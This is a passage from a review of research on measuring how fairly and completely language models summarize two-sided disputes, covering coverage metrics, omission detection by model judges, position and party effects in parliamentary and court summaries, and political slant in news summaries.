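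They compared this score and several older ones with two legal experts' ratings of how well 87 summaries covered the arguments. All the scores used the same list of important passages. The correlations with the experts' ratings were 0.54 for the simplest form of ROUGE, 0.52 for BERTScore, 0.54 for the best version of SummaC and 0.59 for their own score, or 0.64 with a different model as judge. The best of these accounts for only about two fifths of the variation in the experts' ratings. Counting shared words works about as well as an entailment model once someone has listed what a summary should contain. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) similarly found that word overlap did better than most trained checkers on hotel descriptions and reviews, which were unlike the checkers' training data.

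### Questions with two answers

Other scores are based on questions. In the usual procedure, as Laban and colleagues describe it, a program generates questions from one text, answers each of them once from the source and once from the summary, and compares the answers. Questions generated from the summary test whether its content is right, while those generated from the source can reveal omissions. For example, "What did the builder call the deeper digging in his email?" can be answered from the record but not from a summary that leaves the email out.

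The method assumes that the source gives one answer to each question. In the building dispute, "Who ordered the deeper foundations?" has two answers, and a program that finds the builder's answer first will mark as correct a summary that gives only that answer. Asking what each party says would fix this, but writing those questions requires a list of the parties' positions, and making that list is much of the work of writing a fair summary.

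### Model judges and missing facts

Many recent studies use a language model to grade the summary. The model receives the source, the summary and an instruction, and returns a verdict or a score. It can process both parties' filings together and, in principle, detect when a sentence states one party's allegation as fact.

Good automatic judges mostly agree with people about whether the source supports a given sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with an annotator who had labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. Some errors are hard to label, and *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a separate category for sentences that merge distinct pieces of information in a way that makes their accuracy difficult to assess. Summaries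 of disputes are likely to contain such sentences, because a summarizer with little space will tend to put a claim and the reply to it in one sentence.

Judges are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes of medical consultations, where a missing fact can be dangerous. They first repaired the notes until each contained the core facts of its transcript, then made flawed copies with one change each. The main comparison used 293 copies with a missing fact and 202 with something added or altered. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower mark than the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Across eight judge setups, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

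In practice, nobody has the intact copy to compare with. The best of the judges that gave marks flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is no better than chance. When asked a yes-or-no question about completeness, the judge flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The researchers think that asking "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text.

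The main tests used one GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off, which is how many companies run such checks to save money. A Gemini-family judge did somewhat better on single notes, but in the paired test it also scored far lower on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on additions and alterations (0.95 and 0.96). Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study involved a different task, using AI-drafted messages to patients, so it suggests only that the gap may be specific to machines.

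The best judge did worse when some of the missing fact remained in the note. It scored 0.69 when no trace remained, 0.61 when a fragment did and 0.53 when the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else. A summary that keeps the owner's denial but drops her email resembles the case where a fragment remained. The denial still gives some answer to the claim, which makes it even harder for a judge to notice that the persuasive part is missing.

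Breaking up the task helped. One program listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure cost about a tenth as much and flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, so even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions.

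Two other recent methods avoid the open question in different ways. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change the source and leave the summary alone. Their program replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much less probable the summary becomes in the eyes of a language model:

dependence = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

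Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's words. If the source were changed so that the builder's email blamed the owner's change of plan, a summary that mentions the builder's measuring mistake should become less probable, while one that omits the email should hardly be affected. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method ranked a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it 76% to 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the best checker that only read the texts. But much of the signal came from wording. After the researchers corrected for the effect of harmless paraphrases, a simpler version of the method fell to between 59% and 62%. The excerpts it read were also short, at most 3,500 characters.

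The method also works only for facts that somebody has already picked out, so someone still has to decide which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a detector trained to do this using summaries that hospital doctors wrote before language models were common. Two clinicians reviewed the omissions it found in 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful ones per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline made only of language models. A detector for disputes would need many old summaries that both parties considered fair, and the parties often disagree about which facts matter. Language models can disagree about this too. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models' grades agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, a different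 pair of models reached 0.66.

Checklists can catch omissions by using a more specific question. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes an item on whether a summary leaves out "information whose absence makes something it does state misleading", such as a condition on which a decision depended. This item fits the exchange about the locks well, because a judge can start from "the owner admits changing the locks" and look in the record for whatever qualifies it. But the same checklist was revised to match human annotators, who were lenient. One revision allowed a summary to report only one of a speaker's views when the speaker had expressed mixed views. A judge tuned this way would accept a summary that keeps the owner's admission and omits her explanation.

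### Scores made for fairness

A coverage score becomes a fairness score when researchers compute it for each side and compare. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, do this for summaries of Swiss court decisions. A model extracts the facts from a decision, labels each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one party, and checks which of them the summary includes. The score is

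favourability = share of favourable points included − share of unfavourable points included

If a summary includes all ten of the builder's claims and four of the owner's ten answers, the difference is 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 in the builder's favour.

The score is easy to understand but depends heavily on the labels. Cho and colleagues used two judge models. For summaries written from the perspective of a plaintiff's lawyer, one measured a slight tilt towards the plaintiff (0.022) and the other a slight tilt away (−0.019), so a bias this small could easily come from the judge. Three annotators with Swiss legal training also rated summaries of ten decisions and saw broadly the same patterns as the models. Agreement among the annotators on how well the summaries covered the facts was 0.61, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90.

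Li and colleagues build their two measures on entailment. For Equal Coverage, a model splits the summary into simple statements, and an entailment model estimates how strongly each source document supports each statement. Averaging over all documents gives *p*, and averaging over the documents of group *k* alone gives *p*ₖ. With *K* groups,

Equal Coverage = (1/*K*) Σₖ |*p* − *p*ₖ|

A score of zero means the summary is perfectly fair. If average support for a summary's statements is 0.60 from the builder's filing and 0.30 from the owner's, the overall average is 0.45 and the score is 0.15.

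This treats a tilt towards the builder and one towards the owner alike. To find out whether a summarizer favours accusers in general, one needs the direction as well, and Coverage Parity keeps it. For every document in a large collection, the program subtracts the summary's overall average from the average for that document, then takes the mean of these differences for each group:

Coverage Parity = (1/*K*) Σₖ |mean difference for group *k*|

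If a model favours the accuser by the amounts above in half of all disputes and the accused by as much in the other half, its average Equal Coverage is 0.15, but its Coverage Parity is 0 because the errors cancel. If it favours the accuser every time, both scores are 0.15. Li and colleagues compared groups such as positive and negative reviews, but the formula would work equally well for accusers and accused. They also repeatedly resampled the 25 summaries that people had rated. Coverage Parity matched the raters' judgement of which side had received too much space in 95% of the samples, while an older measure based on proportions matched it in 5%.

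Both measures have a problem with admissions when applied to a lawsuit. Both filings fully support the sentence "The owner changed the locks on 14 June", because the owner admits it. The sentence therefore counts equally for both parties, although it is half of the builder's accusation and leaves out the owner's answer. Any undercutting answer that starts by conceding a fact would cause the same distortion.

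### Claims kept with their answers

All of these fairness scores compare totals for each party, and totals do not show whether claims appear with their own answers. To show that, a score has to work with pairs:

rebuttal retention = claims kept together with their rebuttal ÷ all claims kept that have a rebuttal in the record

In the 200-word summaries of the building dispute, rebuttal retention is 1 in 10 when the summary names every claim first, 2 in 6 when it uses equal space, and 3 in 3 when it allots space in proportion to the filings. The summary that scores 3 in 3 omits seven exchanges, so rebuttal retention means little without the share of claims kept. A bare denial would also count as a rebuttal, so it makes sense to record separately whether the summary keeps the reason for the rebuttal.

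No published benchmark seems to report this share. Cunningham and colleagues come close with balance-consistency, the share of proposals whose net support or net opposition in the debate carries over to the summary. But this too uses the overall balance of arguments about each proposal. Rebuttal retention would require matching individual arguments between a debate and its summary, which they leave for future work.

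The nearest equivalent is *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models shorten background documents for later use. In 1,364 of its test cases, a fact holds only under a stated condition, and the shortened text has to keep both. Gemma-4-31B kept the condition in 85% of cases and every required statement in 71%, while the figures for GPT-5.4-mini were 50% and 37%. The texts averaged only about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the instructions told the models to retain necessary qualifiers. A condition in a neutral text is different from an opponent's answer, and the condition figures include cases where the condition survived without the fact it limits. But the test does check paired statements, and a version with claims and rebuttals would need few changes.

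Judging such pairs seems feasible. Man and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a shortened text contained a particular statement, and its answers matched people's on 93% of 300 decisions. Measuring rebuttal retention takes two such decisions per exchange, and if errors are independent, both will be right about 86% of the time.

Finding the pairs is harder. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether models could recognize if one argument in parliamentary speeches attacked, supported or was unrelated to another. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct in 74% of cases, not far below the rate at which the human annotators agreed with each other. Pairs may be easier to find in lawsuits, because a defendant often answers the claim paragraph by paragraph and cites the paragraph numbers.

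## Experiments on who and what is left out

Few experiments test whether a summary keeps the answer to a particular claim. Most measure something coarser, such as whose contributions a summary keeps or which kinds of information it loses. The largest experiment on political argument uses European Parliament debates, in which about 25 people speak one after another.

### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

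*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* covers 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. The researchers chose debates this old because they wanted official English translations alongside the original transcripts, and the Parliament stopped producing these translations after that term. Five models wrote the summaries: Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 from OpenAI, and two much smaller models that anyone can download, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarized every debate by four methods, using each method on both the translation and the original, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

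In the simplest method, the model received the whole transcript at once. The researchers then scored each speaker separately, using the reconstruction method described earlier. A speaker the summary ignores scores about 0.

To see whether speaking order mattered, they fitted a curve to the scores. If *x* is the place of a speech in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the curve is

logit(expected score) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

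The logit transformation keeps the expected score between 0 and 1. A negative *b* lowers scores as the debate goes on, and a positive *c* bends the curve back up. Together they can produce a U-shaped curve, in which speakers in the middle score lowest. The last three columns below come from putting the published coefficients into the formula.

| Model | *a* | *b* | *c* | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
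| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.17 | −4.41 | 3.31 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −2.82 | 2.04 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −0.84 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | −1.84 | −2.76 | 3.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | −2.37 | −1.83 | 2.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The researchers conclude that summaries neglect the middle of a debate. That describes Phi-4 and Gemma 3 well, since their summaries left out many of the middle speakers. But the Claude models' scores dropped steeply after the opening and hardly recovered, so their summaries neglected everyone who didn't speak early.

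The researchers call GPT-5 the exception to the order effect in one place, but write elsewhere that all the models show a strong one. By their coefficients, GPT-5 had a statistically significant decline less than a fifth as steep as Claude Sonnet 4's, and its *c* was indistinguishable from zero. Later speakers were therefore represented slightly less, and there was no valley.

Some of the drop may be justified. In the European Parliament, the member responsible for a report and the main speakers of the party groups usually speak before the backbenchers, and a good summary might give them more room. The regression has no term for a speaker's role. But speakers' roles can't fully explain the results, because all five models read the same debates, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end while the Claude models favoured the start.

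### Language and party

Speaking order mattered more than language in every model, but language mattered too. The researchers ranked the Parliament's languages by number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had learned from. Speakers of languages with fewer articles got lower scores. The gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, though the researchers had expected it to disappear. They suspect the cause is the translations, which often went through a third language and may have lost detail.

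Some of the gap could also be measurement error, because the scoring compares an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that handles less common languages less well. Still, in the Claude summaries, speakers who did not use English scored clearly lower than those who did. The Phi-4 and Gemma 3 summaries had no visible language gap, but only because speakers in the middle of a debate scored close to zero in every language.

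When the researchers compared parties with speaking order held constant, left-of-centre groups fared better in both Claude models' summaries. Phi-4's summaries had a similar tilt, but the researchers could measure it only with methods that made the model leave out fewer speakers.

The gap between parties appeared mainly in recall. The summaries kept more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, but did not attribute noticeably more false statements to other speakers. One scoring rule contributes to this pattern. A speaker whom the summary ignores gets a recall of 0 but a precision of 1, because nothing false appears under that person's name. Differences between the speeches may also contribute. If left-of-centre members made more concrete proposals in these debates, for instance, a summarizer with no political leaning might keep more of what they said.

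### Beginnings, middles and ends

A position effect occurs when a passage's place in the input affects how well a summary represents it. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in six models of that time and ten collections of texts. The models' summaries drew much more heavily on the first fifth of the source than human summaries did. Within the text a model could take in at once, the first and last tenths supplied far more than their share of the summary.

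Important content often does come at the beginning, so Ravaut and colleagues also controlled for its position. They gave the models five or seven documents, only one of which was relevant and labelled as such, and varied its position. Summaries were worse when the relevant document was neither first nor last. In the reverse experiment, they kept the first and last documents and replaced the ones between with random documents. Llama-2-13B still reached 98% of its usual score on sets of seven scientific texts, and the models kept between 78% and 90% of their usual scores on sets of five news articles. They had evidently made little use of the middle documents even when those were relevant.

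Similarly, in the Canadian court cases studied by Elaraby and Litman, all eight models took most of their material from the beginning and end of a decision, whereas the human summaries had no fixed pattern. Summaries tended to keep fewer of the important arguments when those arguments appeared later on average, but the correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.21 across the full set).

The experiment closest to summarizing a two-sided record used tweets in different dialects. When Olabisi and Agrawal sorted the tweets by dialect before summarizing them, the summaries could favour whichever group came first, according to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025). But Elaraby and Litman found a weaker link between an argument's position and its coverage when they repeated their test on scientific articles, and the link was mostly not statistically significant.

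*Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the pattern to the tasks models are trained on. Tasks that require recalling information from far back in a text produce a preference for the beginning, and tasks that depend mostly on recent text produce a preference for the end. Models trained on both neglect the middle. If this explanation is right, the information is still available to the model, and asking for it differently might retrieve it.

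Newer models can take in whole books, and their selections look different. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels averaging about 147,000 tokens and matched every summary sentence to the chapters it described. The human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia skipped 22% of the chapters, while GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24% and the small Qwen 2.5 (7b) 43%. The models' averages include runs in which they worked from memory with only the title, so they probably overstate how much a model skips when it has the book.

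Even GPT 5.4, which skipped fewer chapters than people did, gave more weight to later chapters. On a scale from 0 (the start of a novel) to 1 (the end), the average position of the chapters covered was 0.54 for human summaries and 0.57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shift was small but tended to grow with model size. It was also larger when the models had the full text than when they had only the title, which suggests that it arises when they process the text.

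Hicke and colleagues also examined the weights in Qwen 3.5 (9b) that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. When the model summarized a 17-chapter novel, the chapter with the most weight was one described in the sentence it was writing 86% to 95% of the time. For a 51-chapter novel, the figure was 25% to 33%.

The older models mostly favoured beginnings, the Claude models favoured early speakers, and the newest models in these experiments lean towards endings. A user therefore can't tell which side of a dispute a position effect will help without testing the particular model with the documents in both orders.

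### Court files and rare facts

Unlike the novels, which each have one author and one plot, a court file contains documents by different people with opposed interests, so it is closer to the building dispute. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 American civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025, with files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website, had already summarized each case. The researchers compared the models' summaries with the experts' using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and the terms of any settlement.

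Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 67% of the checklist details in its summaries matched the experts' versions, but it included only about 55% of the experts' details. For 10 of the 12 models, the first figure was at least ten points higher than the second. Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than invention. The real difference may be larger, because correct details that the experts left out also lower the first figure.

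The models leave some material out simply because they write less. On the longest files, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while the commercial models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800. Scores were also lower on longer files. On a 100-point scale that combines both kinds of error, GPT-4.1 fell from 57.9 on the shortest files to 47.3 on the longest, although it can read a million tokens at once. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 52.6 on the shortest files and 55.4 on the longest, even though the researchers had to cut the longest ones to fit its input limit.

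The kind of information the models left out matters more than the amount. They reliably reported the filing date and the judge's name, but scored below 0.2 out of 1 on settlements, court monitoring and related cases. Such facts seldom appear in a file, and usually near the end, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. Settlement terms appeared in only eight of the 100 cases, so the exact scores mean little, but the pattern is worrying for the owner. Her email may appear in the record just once, as an attachment, while the builder repeats in every filing that she ordered the deeper foundations, so a summarizer that gives more weight to repeated claims will include the allegation and omit the email.

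Dou and colleagues report their results by type of information, not by party, so it is still unknown whether the summaries left out more information from the defendants than from the plaintiffs.

### Summarizing in steps

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tried to protect neglected speakers by instructing models to "give equal attention to all speakers". The instruction made no significant difference to the effect of speaking order in any of the five models. It did lower all of GPT-5's scores, from 0.50 to 0.32 for the opening speaker and from 0.42 to 0.28 in the middle, calculated the same way as before.

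The other remedy was hierarchical summarization, in which the model first summarizes each contribution separately and then combines the results. In the parliamentary experiment, the model filled in a form for every speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a few quotations. In the one-round version, it wrote the debate summary directly from these forms. In the two-round version, it first wrote four summaries across all the speeches, one each for positions, issues, arguments and proposals, and then merged them.

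The table gives the expected scores at the start, middle and end of a debate, again calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Whole transcript at once | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
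| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

Two rounds flattened the curve for all five models. One round was much less reliable. It changed little for the Claude models, and it worsened the imbalance for Phi-4 and Gemma 3 because the last speakers gained a lot while those in the middle gained almost nothing.

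With two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 represented middle speakers better but the opening speaker worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the opening speaker lost far more representation than the middle speakers gained. A summary can become fairer between speakers in this way without giving readers much more information. The method also didn't remove the party differences, and it had no evident benefit for most speakers of other languages.

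Ravaut and colleagues had earlier found that stepwise summarization often makes summaries worse. They cut long texts into blocks of about 1,500 words, summarized each block and then summarized the summaries. They used 225 texts whose important content began only after the first 1,200 words, which should have favored the method. It worked well on scientific papers but seemed to worsen summaries of government reports, news and television scripts. It also failed with GPT-3.5, the strongest model they tried, which did better when simply asked to pay attention to the middle of the text.

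The parliamentary researchers attribute the difference to structure. Scientific papers have sections with known functions, and the researchers' forms impose a similar structure on speeches, whereas a cut after 1,500 words may fall in the middle of an argument. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the one-round version used the same forms and was unreliable. Regrouping by theme seems to matter more, but no experiment has yet separated its effect from that of simply adding another round. One way to test this would be to run a second round on arbitrary groups of speeches.

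Court files show another drawback. Dou and colleagues had models read a file in pieces of 16,000 tokens and update the checklist after each piece. The models found a share of the experts' details that was 28 points higher than the average for summaries by the five best commercial models. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since a checklist, unlike a summary, doesn't need to be short. Errors also accumulated, because wrong entries from early pieces tended to stay in the checklist until the end. The best version of this method had a combined score of 38.8, while GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 by reading the whole file for each item.

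The parliamentary procedure would need a different second round for a lawsuit. Sorting everything into positions, arguments and proposals separates the owner's denial from her email and may put the builder's claim far from both. Grouping by exchange would keep them together, with everything on the foundations from both filings first, then everything on the locks. The first round is also risky if the model sees one filing at a time, because "paragraph 14 is denied" can't be understood without the builder's paragraph 14.

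### Opposing opinions in short texts

Li and colleagues looked at whether models favour one kind of opinion, rather than at the effect of speaking order. They used the two coverage measures described earlier, on which 0 is perfectly fair, and tested 13 models on product reviews, two collections of tweets and two of news articles.

In the reviews, all 13 models gave more coverage to negative opinions than to positive ones, but the lean was small. Coverage Parity, which measures a systematic lean over many summaries, was between 0.008 and 0.022, compared with about 0.141 for summaries built to be as lopsided as possible. In one collection of tweets, however, all the models leaned towards people who supported the person or idea under discussion, and in one collection of news they all leaned towards articles that rejected the claim at issue.

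The majority in a set of reviews usually gained coverage as well. When most reviews were negative, the positive ones lost coverage in all six models for which Li and colleagues give details. When most were positive, the negative ones lost coverage in five of the six. Positive reviews generally lost more coverage when outnumbered than negative reviews did. With Gemma2-27b, for example, coverage of positive reviews in the minority fell 0.076 below average, compared with 0.005 for negative ones. This supports the idea that accusations survive shortening better than defences do, but only mildly, because the reviews averaged 40 words and satisfied customers weren't replying to dissatisfied ones.

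Training can reduce such leanings. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* presents a training method, FairPO, and tests it on three small models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The model summarizes a full set of documents, then summarizes it again with some documents removed from the group it had favoured, and a third time with some removed from the group it had neglected. It is then trained to imitate the fairest of the three summaries and avoid the least fair. The training gives more weight to examples that offset the model's usual lean.

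The results, averaged over reviews and two collections of tweets, were as follows. Equal Coverage is the imbalance within single summaries.

| Model | Equal Coverage, before → after | Coverage Parity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.013 → 0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.051 → 0.040 | 0.016 → 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.014 → 0.005 |

The systematic lean shrank by 60% to 75%, but the imbalance of a typical summary shrank by only 12% to 21%. Much of the improvement came from errors that now cancel out over many summaries. That may be enough for a shop with thousands of products, but the owner in the building dispute has only one summary and gains little if the next defendant's summary is too generous.

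Human raters compared 30 pairs of review summaries. In each pair, one summary came from a model trained with FairPO and the other from the same model after more conventional preference training. The raters judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other summary fairer in nine. An instruction about fairness also reduced the lean in all three models, unlike the instruction in the parliamentary experiment. However, the instruction made Gemma 2's summaries much worse, which FairPO did not. A model judge preferred the originals for relevance by 51 percentage points.

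### From twenty-five speakers to two parties

A summary of a parliamentary debate can leave out a speaker entirely, but a summary of a lawsuit is unlikely to leave out the defendant. It will instead omit parts of her filing, which barely affects speaker-by-speaker scores. Members of the Parliament also seldom answer each other point by point, so even a perfect score for every speaker would be little evidence that a summary includes the rebuttals to the claims it reports.

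Position could still affect the summary when there are only two documents, in a way that doesn't show up in a debate of many short speeches. Suppose a model favours the first and last fifths of the record, which in the building dispute means 1,600 words at each end. If the builder's 2,000-word statement comes first, 80% of it lies in the favoured part, compared with 27% of the owner's 6,000 words. The percentages are the same if the owner's statement comes first. The shorter statement benefits in either order because the neglected middle consists mostly of the longer one. Swapping the documents would therefore not reveal this effect, so an experimenter would also have to try statements of equal length.

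It is hard to say how large the effect would be. The building record is only 8,000 words long, far shorter than the novels and most of the court files, and GPT-5's order effect was already slight in 2025. The results on language may carry over more directly, since the parties to an international arbitration sometimes file documents in different languages. Some disputes also resemble a debate or a set of reviews. If twelve homeowners sue the same builder and each files a statement about late work, his single answer is outnumbered, which is what put positive reviews at a disadvantage.

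## Experiments on political slant and framing

A summary can cover all the main points of both parties and still push readers towards one side through framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman described framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them easier to notice and remember. By doing this, a writer can define a problem, name its cause, judge the people involved and suggest a remedy.

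Here are two one-sentence summaries of the builder's case:

- "A homeowner has not paid the last $30,000 for an extension that her builder says he finished in May, and on 14 June she changed the locks."
- "A builder is suing for the last $30,000 on an extension that, the owner says, still lacks two windows and part of its roof and that his crew had stayed away from for three weeks."

In the sentence about the locks, the problem is an unpaid bill, caused by an owner who kept the work and shut the builder out, which suggests that she should pay. In the sentence about the roof, the problem is an unfinished house, caused by a crew that stopped coming, which suggests that the builder should finish the job first. Neither sentence states a judgment or a remedy, but most readers will infer both. Both sentences would pass a faithfulness check, because every fact comes from the record and disputed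 claims are attributed.

Most experiments on framing use American political news because its two sides are already labeled. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) had models write a single neutral summary from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers' reports of the same event, a task that many later researchers adopted. Their 3,564 events come from AllSides, a website that shows such reports side by side and adds a summary by its own experts.

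Lee and colleagues distinguish informational bias, a slanted choice of facts, from lexical bias, a slanted choice of words. In headlines about a fatal shooting in Portland, one outlet wrote "suspect" and "protester" where another wrote "gunman" and "victim". To score a summary, they look up its positive and negative words in a dictionary that rates how emotionally arousing each word is. They ignore words that also appear in the expert's summary and add up the ratings of the rest. In a test on 50 pairs of summaries, the score matched human annotators' judgments of which summary was more biased 80% of the time. However, the score measures word choice. The two sentences about the extension contain hardly any emotional words, so they would probably score about the same.

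### News from left, centre and right

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of political slant in news summaries, using a collection they built called FairNews. They started with an archive of 2.7 million American articles and grouped them into events by matching articles that appeared within three days of each other and used similar vocabulary. They kept only events covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher, as rated by AllSides, and dropped those whose articles totaled 5,000 words or more. This left 181 events with 742 articles, about four per event.

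The 13 models come from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which anyone can download. They range in size from about 1 billion parameters to 72 billion. Each model summarized every event four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first.

The researchers used five measures:

- **Neutral tone:** the share of sentences that a sentiment classifier labels neutral.
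- **Equality:** a second classifier labels each sentence left, centre or right, and the score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares.
- **Proportion:** the same classifier estimates the mix of leanings in the whole summary, and the score is the distance between this mix and the mix of publishers in the source.
- **Names kept:** the share of people, organizations and other named things in the source that the summary mentions.
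- **Tone towards names:** how far the sentiment towards the two most frequent names differs between source and summary.

The distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure the smallest shift that turns one mix into another. In one of the researchers' examples, the sources are one third each left, centre and right, while the summary is 11% left, 33% centre and 56% right. About 0.223 of the total has to move two steps along the scale, from left to right, so the distance is 2 × 0.223, or about 0.45.

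The table compares a mid-sized model from each family with the largest one, using scores averaged over the four orders. Higher is better for neutral tone and names kept, and lower is better for the rest.

| Model | Neutral tone | Equality gap | Distance from source mix | Names kept | Change in tone towards names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.103 | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.452 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.091 | 0.296 |
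| Llama 3, 8B | 0.441 | 0.590 | 0.413 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.417 | 0.613 | 0.420 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.411 | 0.553 | 0.470 | 0.093 | 0.282 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.533 | 0.496 | 0.589 | 0.080 | 0.297 |

The mid-sized model did better in 12 of these 15 comparisons, so Huang and colleagues recommend mid-sized models. The advantage is clearest for Llama 3, where the 8B model beat the 70B one on every measure. Results were mixed in the other two families. Gemma 3 12B was the best of its family on four measures but the worst on proportion, and Qwen 2.5 72B was the best of its family on neutral tone and equality but also the worst on proportion. These results show that a larger model isn't reliably fairer, but they don't show how today's largest models would do, because the study included no leading commercial model.

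To test whether summaries leaned left or right, the researchers used only events with equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, so a balanced summary should be about a third of each. In the models' summaries, the centrist share was between 4% and 22%. The right-leaning share was larger than the left-leaning share for 10 of the 13 models and reached 66% for Gemma 3 27B. The exceptions were three of the smallest models, including Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had the largest left-leaning share at 54%.

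The shortage of centrist content appeared in every model's summaries, and the researchers suspect that the cause is either something the models' training data have in common or summarizing itself. The shortage could also come from the measurement, because the source's shares are based on ratings of publishers, while the summary's shares come from a classifier. If the classifier seldom labels anything "centre", even a word-for-word copy of the articles would appear to lack centrist content. Running the classifier on the articles as well would show how much of the shortage is real.

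### Asking for fairness

Huang and colleagues also tested four prompts meant to reduce bias on one mid-sized model from each family. In one, they told the model to avoid political bias and balance the perspectives, and in another they told it only that it was an unbiased assistant. A structured prompt listed steps, such as identifying the different sides and not adding opinions. The longest prompt included each article's publisher and political leaning, along with an instruction to represent each viewpoint in proportion.

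No prompt helped in every case, but the structured one gave the most consistent results. The effects of the others depended heavily on the model. The prompt that included the publishers' political leanings raised the share of neutral sentences most, but its summaries overlapped less with their sources. For Gemma 3 12B, the average ROUGE score for single words fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. In all three model families, the prompts also made the summaries mention slightly fewer of the names in the source.

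The structured prompt would be risky for summarizing a lawsuit. It includes an instruction to note alternative views if they are "implied or inferable from the text". This may restore a perspective that a one-sided newspaper article left out, but with court filings the model could attribute to the owner a defence that she never raised.

Another remedy was to have the largest model in each family compare all the family's summaries of an event and choose the fairest. Llama 3's summaries came closer to equality without getting worse on other measures, and Qwen 2.5's hardly changed. Gemma 3's improved on proportion but got worse on most other measures.

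Sentiment towards named people and organizations barely changed under any of these methods. The researchers suspect that models represent it too deeply for an instruction to change. The measure may also be part of the problem, because it uses only two names per event and few sentences. In one example, articles about a criminal investigation mostly mention the lawyer Rudy Giuliani in neutral sentences that report what he told newspapers. The summary contains the sentence "Giuliani criticises the judge's decision", which counts as negative towards Giuliani although he is the one criticizing. Summaries of lawsuits often describe people denying, disputing and objecting, so this kind of error would be common in them.

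The goals of using neutral language and preserving the force of each side's claims also conflict. If a homeowner's filing says that the builder abandoned her house in the rain, a summary in neutral language will soften her accusation. A prompt that improves the score for one goal is therefore likely to lower the score for the other.

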